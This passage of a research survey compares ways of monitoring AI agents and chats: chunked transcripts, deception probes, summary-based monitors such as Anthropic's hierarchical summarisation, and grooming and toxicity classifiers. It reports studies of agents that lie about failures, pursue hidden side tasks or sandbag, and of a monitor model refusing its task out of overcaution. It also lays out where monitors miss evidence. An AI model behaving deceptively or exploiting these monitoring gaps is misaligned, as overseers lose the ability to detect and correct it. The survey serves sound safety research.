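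Some of the extra flags may also be wrong. The auditor agreed well with human experts on 155 rounds (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.73), but Xu and colleagues did not separately check the cases it flagged only when given the history. The auditor's prompt also includes later rounds, which a live monitor would not have.

These results don't contradict the chunking project, because the auditor's prompt marked one round as the target and supplied the rest of the transcript for reference, instead of asking for one verdict on the whole. The chunking project did not try this format, which combines the narrow focus of a chunk with access to distant evidence. GPT-5 is also a much stronger model than GPT-4.1 mini, so the format may explain only part of the difference in results.

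A judge can also have explicit instructions to make these comparisons. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents under pressure, the judge has to compare the agent's earlier claims with later tool results and with its final account to the user. It must also treat a badly truncated record as unavailable, never as honest by default. Scoring a transcript by its highest-scoring chunk breaks this rule, because the transcript counts as clean if every chunk scores low, even when the evidence is split between two chunks.

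### What chunking cannot add

Sometimes the evidence is in neither one passage nor two. An agent that quietly does worse than it can may produce exactly the transcript of a less capable agent, and only a second run under different conditions would reveal the difference. *The Oversight Gap* gives a limit on what any monitor can achieve from one transcript:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations flagged and the share of clean transcripts passed. The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distribution of transcripts with violations differs from that of clean ones. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no transcript could come from both. With a TV of 0.2, the best possible monitor would have a balanced accuracy of 60%.

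Chunking cannot raise this limit, because every chunk comes from the same transcript. If the chunked monitor catches something that the whole-transcript monitor missed, the whole-transcript monitor already had the evidence. Better instructions might help as much as chunking. In one of the paper's tests, an assistant gave the wrong type of value, such as a blood type instead of a delivery address. Telling the monitors to check the type raised their average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%, with no change to the transcripts.

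When TV is 0, the monitor needs new evidence. Models asked to imagine a second run and compare it with the first scored 50.4%, about chance. With a real second run and the same comparison rule, they scored 90.0%. These tests covered leaks of one customer's data to another, so the figures may not apply to sandbagging, but the need for new evidence when TV is 0 does.

### Which tokens a trained probe reads

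Research on trained deception probes has mostly used short responses and varied which tokens the probe reads. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on simple factual statements. Each statement appears once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe reads the same words both times, so it has to learn how the instruction changed the model's activations.

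The researchers varied the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens each probe read. The tokens could be the first five or ten of the response, all but the last five or ten, or only the formatting tokens of the chat template. On Gemma 2 9B, the choice of tokens explained 0.6% of the variance in AUC and the choice of instructions explained 70.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 0.3% and 71.0%.

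How much variance a factor explains depends on the options tested. The study's instructions were diverse, and some were controls unrelated to deception, which would have increased the share due to instructions if the 2,000 probes included them. The training responses were also single sentences, so the result is weak evidence about moving a probe from a whole transcript to a chunk. But it suggests that a developer should first check whether the training instructions match the deception of interest. On one set of questions where the model lies under pressure, the standard instructions gave an AUC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing, compared with 0.697 for instructions about dishonesty under pressure.

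Token choice mattered more in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026), which compared reading a single token with reading the whole response. On deception unlike the training data, a logistic regression probe had an AUC of 0.722 when it averaged over the response and 0.571 when it read only the last token. For sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, probes that read only the last token did best. The replies in that dataset follow a template and usually differ only at the end, so averaging diluted the signal. Mean pooling had the same problem with long prompts, but these replies are only about a dozen tokens long.

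### From the prompt to the response

A probe can also be trained at one token position and used at another. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tests this on Llama 3.1 70B. Some system prompts instruct the model to deceive. Others only give it a reason to, such as saying that reporting a factory injury would bring heavy fines. Any deception that follows this second kind of prompt counts as spontaneous. The probes read either the last token of the prompt or the tokens of the response.

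| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, response | Spontaneous, response | 93.4% |
| Instructed, last prompt token | Spontaneous, response | 89.3% |
| Spontaneous, last prompt token | Spontaneous, last prompt token | 53.0% |
| Spontaneous, response | Instructed, response | 98.0% |

The second row shows that a probe can transfer from the prompt to the response and from instructed to spontaneous deception at the same time. This was the best combination Luikham tried for training on instructed deception. It worked well at layer 35 but was no better than chance at layers 20 and 25.

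Luikham trained other probes on instructed responses to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty, but their ability to identify the type of deception did not transfer to spontaneous responses. On those, the probes correctly labelled 99.5% of the honest responses but only 16.4% of the fabrications and 39.3% of the omissions.

The third row matters most for early detection. A probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception at the end of the prompt could barely predict whether the model would deceive, so the probes needed the response to detect it. Instructed deception is easier to detect before the response because the prompt already contains the instruction to deceive. A test that uses only instructed deception could therefore make an early monitor look much better than it is. Luikham studied one model, and another language model labelled the spontaneous responses, so the exact figures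 may not hold elsewhere.

### Probes on growing agent sessions

In agent sessions, signs of deception may appear in the model's activations before the deception itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, gave Qwen3-14B tasks with an obstacle, such as a missing file. The agent either reports the failure or covers it up, for example by inventing the file. The researchers trained detectors on the average of the agent's activations up to the step where it commits to reporting the failure or hiding it.

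The detector that used every earlier step had an AUC of 0.894, and one trained and tested without the last seven of those steps had an AUC of 0.904. The two figures probably cover different sessions, because removing seven steps leaves nothing of a short session. Detectors trained on one of these windows also worked well on others, mostly with AUCs above 0.8.

However, an operator cannot cut a session seven steps before a decision the agent has not yet made. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore also ran the same detectors, unchanged, on the first step, the first two steps and so on. The average AUC was 0.512 after one step and 0.800 after ten. They conclude that the signal builds up as the agent works. This is plausible, but they did not train any detectors on these partial transcripts, so the low early scores may be partly due to unfamiliar input. They also report that most detectors were close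 to chance at eleven steps, which would break the trend unless it is a misprint for the first step.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 mostly artificial transcripts, labelled by whether the final response contains a statement that the model should know is false. They then used the probes on long agent sessions. After every tool call, their software asked the agent whether it had done anything the user had not requested, and filled in the answer as "No" and as "Yes". The score is the difference between the probe's outputs for the two answers.

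The probe uses activations only from this short question and answer, but the agent's model processes them with the session so far in its context. The activations can therefore carry evidence from much earlier in the session, which a monitor given an isolated chunk can't see. On SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which some agents are instructed to pursue a hidden side task, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987 and the best text monitor had 0.977. On BashArena, a larger set, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

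The comparison may favour the probes. Every step after the side task begins counts as positive, even if the agent has returned to the main task. The probe's question covers everything the agent has done, while the text monitors scored the current step. The text monitors also could not read the agent's system prompt, which can influence the activations that the probes read. However, a probe that detected only the instruction to pursue a side task would do badly, because it would also flag the steps before the side task began.

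False alarms remain a concern in long sessions. At a false positive rate of 1% per step, the best probe flagged more of the positive steps than the text monitors did, but Hollinsworth and colleagues set these thresholds on the test data. At that rate, if errors were independent, an honest session of 50 steps would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. On BashArena, they replaced the general question with one about a hidden side task, because less specific questions caused false positives in its long sessions. That question suits a test built around hidden side tasks, but an operator may not know in advance what an agent will try to hide.

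## Monitors that read summaries

A summary contains only what another model judged important, whereas chunking keeps the whole transcript and changes only how much the monitor reads at once. If an agent lies about passing its tests, the summary "The agent fixed the bug and reported that all tests passed" is accurate, but it omits the log that exposes the lie. But summaries can shrink hundreds of sessions enough for one monitor to read them together, and some misuse is visible only at that scale. Nearly all the evidence on monitoring from summaries comes from prompted models.

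### What rewriting can remove

Some summarisers are told to drop exact wording. *V-DEAL* (2026), a study of how models handle unsafe videos, instructs its summarisers to paraphrase hateful or unsafe content in neutral language and leave out slurs and procedural details. That makes sense for human readers, but a monitor may need the procedural details to tell usable instructions from a general discussion.

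A summary can also keep a record's key words and still change the monitor's verdict. For example, a summariser might turn "UNVERIFIED: the customer agreed to the deletion" into "The customer agreed to the deletion, although this is unverified", which states the same facts but moves the warning to the end. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tests monitors that approve or reject risky actions in cases like this. The monitors approved 0–4% of the risky actions when the original marker was visible. They approved 42–48% after a summariser and a second model that compresses memory had processed the record, even though the summariser kept the status wording 98% of the time. With a weaker summariser, which kept the wording only 59% of the time, approvals were only about 10 points higher. The test was too small to be sure of that 10-point difference, but the increase from the 0–4% baseline is clear.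 Checking whether key words survive is therefore a poor way to test a summary.

Instead of rewriting the transcript, one model can copy out relevant passages word for word and a second model can judge only those quotes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares this method with a monitor that reads the whole conversation up to the agent's latest action. Both used Gemma 4 26B with prompts. In some of the benchmark's sessions, a user splits a harmful project into several requests, and in others a tool returns a malicious instruction. The table gives the share of harmful sessions caught at a false positive rate of at most 10%, and the share where the first alarm came after the agent's first harmful commitment but before the harmful goal was completed.

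| Source of harm | Monitor reads | AUC | Caught | First alarm on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's requests | Full conversation | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| User's requests | Quotes | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| Tool's output | Full conversation | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Tool's output | Quotes | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90.0% |

Selecting quotes made almost no difference to detection, so a monitor can remain accurate without most of a conversation if the quotes keep the original wording. The method didn't save computation, because the extracting model still had to read everything and each agent message required two model calls instead of one.

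### How Anthropic summarises summaries

The stronger reason to summarise is to see many sessions together. In October 2024, Anthropic launched computer use, which lets Claude operate a computer for the user. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, published by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues in February 2025, describes how the company monitored it. Its example is a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

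The record of one click can be identical in both cases. Suppose a classifier gives each click a harm score of 0.02. The average over 1,000 clicks is still 0.02, the same as for an honest tester, and no single click comes near the threshold. Training the classifier on more clicks would not help, because a click has no correct label by itself. The evidence is the repetition and what the user does between clicks, which a list of scores doesn't record.

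Anthropic's system first summarises each interaction, which consists of one prompt and Claude's output. An interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, but its summary has a few hundred. The summary covers the user's intent, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used.

A model then reads many of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary. A set of 300 summaries, at 300 tokens each, takes up 90,000 tokens, while the original interactions, at 100,000 tokens each, would take up 30 million. The usage summary breaks down what the user has been doing, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions. The model also uses written definitions and examples to assign a harm tier, and Anthropic uses the tier to decide which users its staff should review.

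A reviewer reads the usage summary first. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others, and Anthropic can then warn or ban the user. The summaries have the same access restrictions as the original conversations, so summarising does not bypass privacy rules in this system.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's safety staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, using real traffic and tests by red-teamers. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful. Both figures include summaries rated "Mostly" accurate or complete, the second-highest of four grades.

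Omissions from summaries matter more when the harm occurs in a single interaction than when it is spread across many. If 2% of summaries leave out something important, a click farm with 500 interactions still produces about 490 adequate summaries, so the pattern remains detectable. A user who does something dangerous only once has a 2% chance of going unnoticed, or more if omissions are more common in harmful interactions.

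Sumers and colleagues call the usage summaries highly reliable, but their post gives no error rates for them. They measured the precision and recall of the harm tiers against reviewers' judgements and used the results to improve the prompt, but they don't publish the figures. Recall measured this way could also be too high, because reviewers checked the original text only when the summary already suggested a violation. If a summary left out the harm, the reviewer would probably also have judged the user harmless.

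The system flagged some harms that its list didn't explicitly cover, such as attempts to buy precursors for explosives. Apart from known red-teamers, the worst misuse it found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Anthropic's related system Clio, which summarises and groups conversations across many users, found a similar case. According to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, a group of apparently coordinated accounts was asking Claude for search-engine text, in prompts worded carefully enough to get past the normal filters.

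When the post was published, Anthropic was already extending hierarchical summarisation to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, to help specialists review usage and refine their ideas of what to look for.

### Measuring the benefit of combining sessions

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) reports the error rates that Anthropic's post lacks, though for a different kind of summary. It tests three ways of detecting users who assemble something harmful over several sessions. The first judges each session separately. The second selects the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions and judges them together. The paper's own method, also called Magnet, reduces each session to yes-or-no answers about whether the assistant produced each item on a list, such as email-sending code. It then merges the answers across sessions and flags the user once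 the assistant has produced enough of the items needed for one type of attack. All three methods prompt Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The published percentages fit a test set of 168 harmful and 168 harmless cases, which gives these counts:

| Method | Harmful cases caught | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 | 44.6% | 3 |
| 20 selected messages | 121 | 72.0% | 7 |
| Merged yes-or-no records | 126 | 75.0% | 6 |

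Combining sessions caught far more cases but raised three or four extra false alarms. The two combined methods differed by only five cases, which is weak support for Isak and Dressman's argument that compressing a user's history drops details whose importance becomes clear only later. Mixing in harmless sessions made little difference to either method.

The yes-or-no record is an extreme summary, limited to the parts of each attack that experts listed in advance. The test covered only two kinds of attack. A free-text summary like Anthropic's can include details that nobody listed, such as the explosives precursors, but its omissions are harder to predict.

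### Summaries of short computer tasks

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, independently tested Anthropic's method. Their benchmark, CUAHarm, has 52 harmful tasks for an agent with command-line access, such as disabling a firewall, and 52 ordinary harmful requests, such as writing fake news. They ran nine models as agents and used GPT-4o and three versions of Claude Sonnet as prompted monitors.

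The monitor judges the task after every step, and a single flag marks the task as malicious. In one condition it reads only the agent's actions, and in another it also reads the task instruction and the agent's reasoning. For example, a command that copies pictures into an upload folder looks innocent on its own, but the agent mentions in its reasoning doing it stealthily.

When the monitors saw the instruction and reasoning, they detected 77% of the computer tasks on average, compared with 94% of the ordinary requests. When they saw only the actions, the published detection rates average 65%. The 12-point difference may not come from the reasoning alone, because the monitors that saw the reasoning also saw the instruction. The actions-only figures also exclude tasks that the agent refused before taking any action.

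Tian and colleagues then tried hierarchical summarisation and report a gain of "up to 13%". They tested it with only one agent, Claude 4 Sonnet, and two monitors, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gain was larger with Claude 4 Sonnet as the monitor. They don't say whether the 13% is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points. Elsewhere in the paper they write "percentage points" for differences between rates, which suggests, though not conclusively, that this gain is relative.

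When given the reasoning, the newer monitor caught 40 of the 52 tasks (76.9%). Summaries raised that to about 45 (86.5%) if the reported 13% gain is relative, or about 47 (90.4%) if it is in percentage points. The best reported gain is therefore five or seven tasks, based on a single run with each type of input.

The 77% is recall, though it is often called accuracy, including in the paper's abstract. The monitors judged only harmful tasks, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Some of the gain from summaries may therefore come from monitors flagging more readily. The researchers could have measured a false positive rate by running the monitors on the harmless versions of the tasks, which they used to study why Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused some tasks.

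The experiment also provides little evidence about click farms. Each result is for one task, usually of 8–10 steps, so the summaries could not reveal a pattern across sessions. The summaries may have helped because they restated what a series of commands achieved, or because the model did more processing before giving a verdict.

### A ledger instead of a transcript

In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used a more structured summary on longer sessions. Their simulated agent reads a user's emails to find out what she owes her friends, then pays them. One model reads the full session and fills in a ledger, a short factual record of the relevant events. A second model reads only the ledger and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5. For comparison, an ordinary monitor reads the full session with general instructions to look for suspicious behaviour.

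Every session with a violation has a harmless counterpart that differs only in the violation. The main measure is the suspicion gap:

Δ = mean score of harmful sessions − mean score of harmless sessions

The gap is the average score for harmful sessions minus the average for harmless ones, so averages of 3.4 and 1.8 would give a gap of 1.6. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ordinary monitor's gap shrank to almost zero in sessions of more than 50,000 tokens, while the ledger kept it above 1.5 for most of the four types of violation. Beyond 30,000 tokens, the ordinary monitor could even give harmless sessions higher scores than harmful ones, which Yang and colleagues call paranoia. The ledger helped weaker models less, and Claude Haiku 3.5 gained little on the harder checks.

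The improvement may also come from the prompts. Each ledger prompt specifies one type of violation to check for, such as a payment to the wrong person, while the ordinary monitor isn't told which type to look for. Three of the four ledgers also end with a PASS or FAIL verdict, and the second model is instructed to score an explicit PASS as 1 and a FAIL as at least 4. In those three cases, the model that read the whole transcript had already made the decision, and the second model mostly converted it into a number. The experiment is therefore better evidence that asking a specific question helps than that judging from a summary does.

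A gap of 1.5 also leaves room for many errors. Suppose the second model gives a 4 for every FAIL and a 1 for every PASS. Then:

Δ = 3 × (share of harmful sessions marked FAIL − share of harmless sessions marked FAIL)

The gap would be 1.5 if 75% of harmful sessions and 25% of harmless ones were marked FAIL. That is much better than a gap of zero, but few operators would accept a 25% false positive rate.

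The fourth ledger gives no verdict, so the second model has to recognise a suspicious pattern from the category of payments, their number, the recipients and the amounts. In some cases it didn't, and gave low scores, because the neutral list omitted the warning signs. Only this ledger of the four fits the idea of a purely factual record, so its failure matters more than one case in four normally would.

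On this type of violation, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to act as the ordinary monitor in 80–100% of sessions, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with a financial crime. Describing the job neutrally, as log parsing, avoided these refusals. Yang and colleagues conclude that extraction prompts need to be neutral enough to avoid refusals without hiding what makes the events suspicious.

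### The missing test of trained classifiers

None of these experiments tested a guard model or probe trained on transcripts by giving it summaries instead. No published study seems to have run one trained safety classifier on both raw and summarised versions of the same transcripts.

The nearest results each make only part of the comparison. *LongSafety* (2025) describes a purpose-built evaluator for long-context safety whose accuracy was 92.0% with a summariser and 89.6% without. Llama Guard 3 reached 83.8% in the same comparison, but the paper reports results both with and without the summariser only for the purpose-built evaluator. In *Adapting from Downturns*, Nguyen, Olson and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on summaries, but for a task outside safety. Their classifier reads a description of how a crisis counsellor's replies changed over time and judges whether the counsellor improved.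 Its accuracy rose from 59.2% to 65.1% when they trained the summariser to write descriptions that helped predict the answer; guessing would score 50%. The result suggests that a summariser can be trained to produce text that is useful to a classifier, but they did not train a classifier on full transcripts and test it on summaries.

The direction of the error is hard to predict. A guard trained on dialogue might score a summary too low, because neutral paraphrase removes the phrasing it learned to recognise. It might also score a harmless summary too high, because summarising a long chemistry session in a few hundred words would pack the technical terms close together. A guard that learned to detect refusals from their opening words may also miss a refusal summarised as "the assistant declined".

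A direct test would be to summarise a set of labelled transcripts, then train two copies of the same classifier, one on the transcripts and one on the summaries. The next step would be to run each copy on both the full transcripts and the summaries of the same held-out sessions.

| Trained on | Tested on | What the result would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Transcripts | Normal performance |
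| Transcripts | Summaries | The effect of changing the input without retraining |
| Summaries | Summaries | How much usable evidence the summaries contain |
| Summaries | Transcripts | The effect of the opposite change |

Suppose the first three rows gave recalls of 90%, 50% and 85% at a false positive rate of 1%. Retraining would have recovered 35 of the 40 lost points, so most of the loss would come from unfamiliar text. If the third figure were 55% instead, the summaries would probably be missing the evidence, and the operator would need a better summariser. The researchers should also report results at the original threshold.

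The summariser must not say whether it thinks a session is harmful, because the classifier could learn to copy that opinion, as the second model copied the ledger's verdicts. Repeating the test with word-for-word quotes of the same total length as the summaries would separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of shortening. The test would also need many harmless sessions. With 1,000 of them, 10 false alarms would give a measured false positive rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%.

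A probe might fail even on a summary that contains all the evidence. The probe learned from activations produced while a model was acting, but a summary has no activations until a model processes it, and those activations would come from reading about the action.

The same design would work for summaries of a model's reasoning, which matter to anyone monitoring a model from outside the company that runs it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives developers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic also offers the raw text. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites work by Algaba and colleagues on using reasoning summaries and full traces to predict whether an answer is correct. How much the summaries and traces helped depended on how much of the prompt the reader could see and how capable the reader was. That work concerns correctness, not misuse or deception.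 Researchers could test a trained monitor on an open-weight model's full reasoning and on their own summaries of it, although a company's summariser might leave out different things.

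## Chat moderation and early text classification

Social networks and online games had to judge unfinished conversations long before AI assistants existed. When an adult is grooming a child (building trust in order to abuse them), a moderator wants to know before the two meet, so a classifier that recognises only finished conversations is too late. For insults, however, platforms have mostly scored each comment alone, and experiments from 2020 and 2021 suggested that they lost little by doing so.

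### From finished chats to sliding windows

Early research on detecting grooming mostly served prosecutors, so its classifiers labeled finished chats, or segments of them, as grooming or ordinary conversation. In *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021) asked how early in an ongoing chat a system could raise a warning.

After each new message, their system uses BERT, a small language model from 2018, to classify a window of the latest 50 messages as grooming or not. It then counts how many of the last ten windows BERT has flagged, and raises a warning when the count passes a threshold, normally five. This prevents a single suspicious window from triggering a warning. The system never clears a chat while messages keep arriving, because a groomer could otherwise get past it with a long, harmless opening.

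BERT was trained on segments, which end wherever a conversation pauses for more than 25 minutes, rather than on windows. Vogt and colleagues point out that segments often begin with greetings and windows usually don't, which might confuse the classifier. They relied on the ten-window rule to compensate for the resulting errors and did not train a version on windows for comparison.

The best version had an F1 of 0.89, with a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96. Its median warning came after 18 messages, in grooming chats that average about 2,000 messages. The researchers measured this delay on complete grooming chats but calculated these scores on chat segments, because no public collection contained complete ordinary chats.

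Based on the published precision and recall, the system wrongly flagged about 2.6% of ordinary segments, which average 36 messages. An ordinary chat as long as the average grooming chat would contain about 58 such segments. The system would wrongly flag at least one segment in 78% of these long chats if errors on different segments were independent, but in only 2.6% if the errors all fell on the same few chats. Vogt and colleagues say they don't know how well accuracy on segments approximates accuracy on chats.

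They also tested their classifiers on the openings of segments from a related dataset. BERT-large, the most accurate model in this test, had an F1 of 0.79 on the first 10% of a segment's characters, 0.89 on the first 20% and 0.98 on the whole segment. The classifiers judged each opening only once, so repeated checks can't explain the lower scores. The results include only F1, so it isn't clear whether short openings caused misses or, as with the guards on AI responses, false alarms.

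### The same system on complete grooming chats

An, Ryu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the two-stage system in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* and tested it on 69 complete grooming chats and 11,733 ordinary conversations. It detected all 69 grooming chats, but its precision was 21.5% instead of 82%.

Most of that fall comes from the test set, which has far fewer grooming examples to warn about. With 69 correct warnings, a precision of 21.5% means about 252 false ones. That is 2.1% of the ordinary conversations, slightly less than the 2.6% in the original test. The original test had the same number of ordinary conversations but 1,426 grooming segments, so a much larger share of its warnings were correct.

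An and colleagues also asked whether each warning came at the right moment. Earlier researchers had labelled every message in these chats by its role, such as exchanging personal information, introducing sexual topics or arranging a meeting. A warning counts as well timed only if it falls on a message with a sexual or meeting-related role. The published scores fit these counts:

| System | Ordinary conversations flagged, of 11,733 | Grooming chats flagged, of 69 | Well-timed warnings |
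|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage system, BERT-base | 252 | 69 | 15 |
| Per-message classifier, chat's label on every message | about 7,000 | 69 | fewer than 10 |
| Per-message classifier, separate label for each message | 40 | 69 | 22 |
| The same, with further training on timing | 56 | 68 | 59 |

The two middle rows isolate the effect of labeling each message separately instead of giving it the label of its chat. Both classifiers are fine-tuned RoBERTa models that read the current message and up to 50 earlier ones. The classifier trained on chat labels flagged about 60% of ordinary conversations, while the one trained on message labels flagged 0.3%.

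Copying labels did far less damage in the experiments on AI responses. One likely reason is that grooming chats in the training set average 1,430 messages and ordinary ones 121. Copied labels therefore mark nearly two thirds of all training messages as grooming, including greetings and small talk. A single flagged message is also enough to trigger a warning in the grooming detectors.

The further training in the last row uses reinforcement learning. The classifier gets more points for an early warning on a risky message, loses points for a warning on a harmless one, and gets one point for staying silent through an ordinary conversation. After this training, its warnings came later than those of the two-stage system, but 59 of them fell on risky messages.

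The timing measure puts the two-stage system at a disadvantage. The system warns only after several windows look suspicious, so its warning may fall on an "ok" just after a proposition and count as badly timed. Some early warnings may also be reasonable, since an adult who collects personal details from a self-described child is already behaving suspiciously.

The early warnings could also arise because the classifier learned to recognise where a chat came from. All the grooming chats come from volunteers who posed as children to catch offenders, while the ordinary conversations come from other sites. Vogt and colleagues found passages that triggered warnings but could have come from an ordinary couple. They describe this as a feature that separates the classes in their data but not in reality.

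Differences in chat length could also help a classifier on this test. The grooming chats average 2,050 messages and the ordinary conversations 36. A monitor that flagged one message in 1,000 at random would flag 87% of chats with 2,050 messages and 3.5% of those with 36. It would usually need hundreds of messages to flag a chat, so chance doesn't explain a median delay of 18 messages. But recall near 100% is easy to reach on these data, and nobody has yet tested the systems on long, harmless chats between friends.

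### What a late warning costs

Researchers studying early warnings need a score that combines accuracy with delay. The best-known such score comes from eRisk, a series of shared tasks in which systems read a person's posts in order and try to recognise risks such as depression or problem gambling. *eRISK 2017* (Losada, Crestani and Parapar, 2017) describes the first edition, and *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes the ninth.

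The score is called ERDE, for early risk detection error, and lower is better. A system pays a fixed cost for each missed person and a smaller one for each false alarm. It pays nothing for correctly staying silent. For a correct alarm, it pays a delay cost:

cost = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o))

Here k is the number of messages the system has read and o is the deadline. With a deadline of 50, an alarm after 40 messages gets a penalty of 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−10)), or about 0.00005. An alarm after 60 messages gets a penalty of 1 − 1/(1 + e^10), or about 0.99995. The penalty is exactly 0.5 at 50 messages, and nearly all of the increase happens within five messages on either side, so in practice ERDE works like a strict deadline.

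The penalty for missing a person is normally also 1, so a system that finds everyone late can score worse than one that never flags anyone. Suppose 10 of 100 people are at risk and the penalty for a false alarm is 0.1. A system that flags all ten after 40 messages, along with five people who aren't at risk, has an average penalty of 0.005. If the same alarms come after 60 messages, which is ten messages late, the average is 0.105. A system that never flags anyone averages 0.100. This makes the measure a poor guide for a platform that could still use the late alarms to prevent a meeting.

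Vogt and colleagues used a gentler curve, on which a warning after 40 messages loses 24% of its value and one after 60 loses 35%. They multiplied F1 by the speed of the median correct warning. Using the median also has a weakness, because it stays the same whether the slowest warnings come after 100 messages or 1,000.

Both measures count from the start of the conversation, although harm starts at different points in different chats. Vogt and colleagues found no typical number of messages before a chat became suspicious, and they suggest setting the penalty separately for each chat. The timing tests for AI responses are closer to this approach because they measure from a passage marked as harmful.

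A single combined score also doesn't show which part of a system needs work. *UNSL at eRisk 2021* (2021) separates the classifier, which predicts whether a person seems at risk, from the policy, which determines when there is enough evidence to raise an alarm. In the grooming system, BERT is the classifier and the ten-window rule is the policy, so an operator can change the rule without retraining BERT.

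### Toxic comments with and without the previous one

Research on toxic comments provides the best evidence that an excerpt can be enough. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two groups of annotators. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the discussion title and the previous comment. The majority label differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine were labeled toxic only when annotators saw the context, and four only when they didn't.

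Two studies from the following year used larger collections. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, compared labels for 10,000 comments from news sites and found that 5.3% changed when annotators saw the parent comment. Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, analysed tweets that Menini and colleagues had labelled with and without up to five earlier tweets. Context changed 12% of those labels. In both collections, context lowered perceived toxicity more often than it raised it, the opposite of the Wikipedia result.

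These percentages understate how much context matters for finding toxic comments, because most comments are obviously harmless with or without it. In the Wikipedia experiment, annotators who saw the parent comment labelled 16 comments as toxic. Annotators who didn't see it labelled only 7 of those 16 as toxic, plus 4 others. If the labels made with context are correct, the annotators without context had a recall of 44% and a precision of 64%.

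Some of that disagreement must be noise, however, because each group gave only three judgements per comment. The experiment also had no second group without context, so it could not measure how often two groups disagree when neither sees the context. A researcher on the tweet analysis reread the tweets whose labels had changed and judged that context was needed in 55% of them. Counting only those tweets would reduce the 12% to between 6% and 7%.

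Pavlopoulos and colleagues then tested whether classifiers benefit from context, using another 20,000 comments. They measured AUC, on which random guessing scores 50%. All the tests used labels from annotators who had seen the parent comment.

| Classifier | Comment alone | With the parent comment |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on comments labelled in context | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| BERT, trained on 100,000 other comments | 78.1% | 81.7% |
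| Perspective, a public toxicity classifier | 79.3% | 81.9% |

The version in the first row was trained and tested on comments with their parents. The other two classifiers were trained only on single comments, and the researchers joined the parent's text to the comment at test time. Changing the unit without retraining did no visible harm, and the apparent gains of two to four points were not statistically significant.

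The test was too small to rule out a useful gain. Only 1.5% of the comments labelled in context were toxic, so each test set of 2,000 contained about 30 toxic comments, and fewer still would depend on context. Xenos and colleagues later studied context-dependent comments directly and found that Perspective made smaller errors on them when it was also given the parent comment. Its errors were still larger than on comments that are clear on their own, perhaps because the people who labelled its training data hadn't seen the parent comments.

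A random comment on a public page can usually be judged on its own, because open abuse is recognizable without context. This finding is much weaker for sarcasm, and the experiments barely test harm that develops over a long conversation. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried showing annotators more of the discussion, but the annotators then tended to ignore the context. The researchers therefore settled on showing one parent comment, which would rarely be enough to reveal grooming.

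### Roblox: from single lines to longer histories

Roblox, a gaming platform with about 144 million daily users, many of them children, has argued that filters on single messages aren't enough. In announcing a detection system called Sentinel, Roblox (2025) explained that friendly messages can take on a different meaning over a longer history. The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025) quotes the company's safety chief, Matt Kaufman, as saying that existing filters look at one or a few lines, while grooming unfolds over a very long time.

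Sentinel still scores messages one at a time. According to the documentation Roblox (2025) published with the code, it collects a user's recent messages and compares each with known harmful patterns. It is meant to find candidates for investigation, so it accepts some false alarms to miss fewer cases. Combining the scores can reveal a user who keeps sending slightly suspicious messages. Sentinel would probably work less well when a message is harmful only because of what the other person has just said.

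Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, examined what gets past Roblox's message filter. They recorded public chat in four games and extracted about two million messages as players saw them after filtering. They grouped the messages into 38,856 conversations of 50 lines each, because a line can be harmless or dangerous depending on the lines around it. They avoided longer blocks partly because language models tend to overlook material in the middle of long texts.

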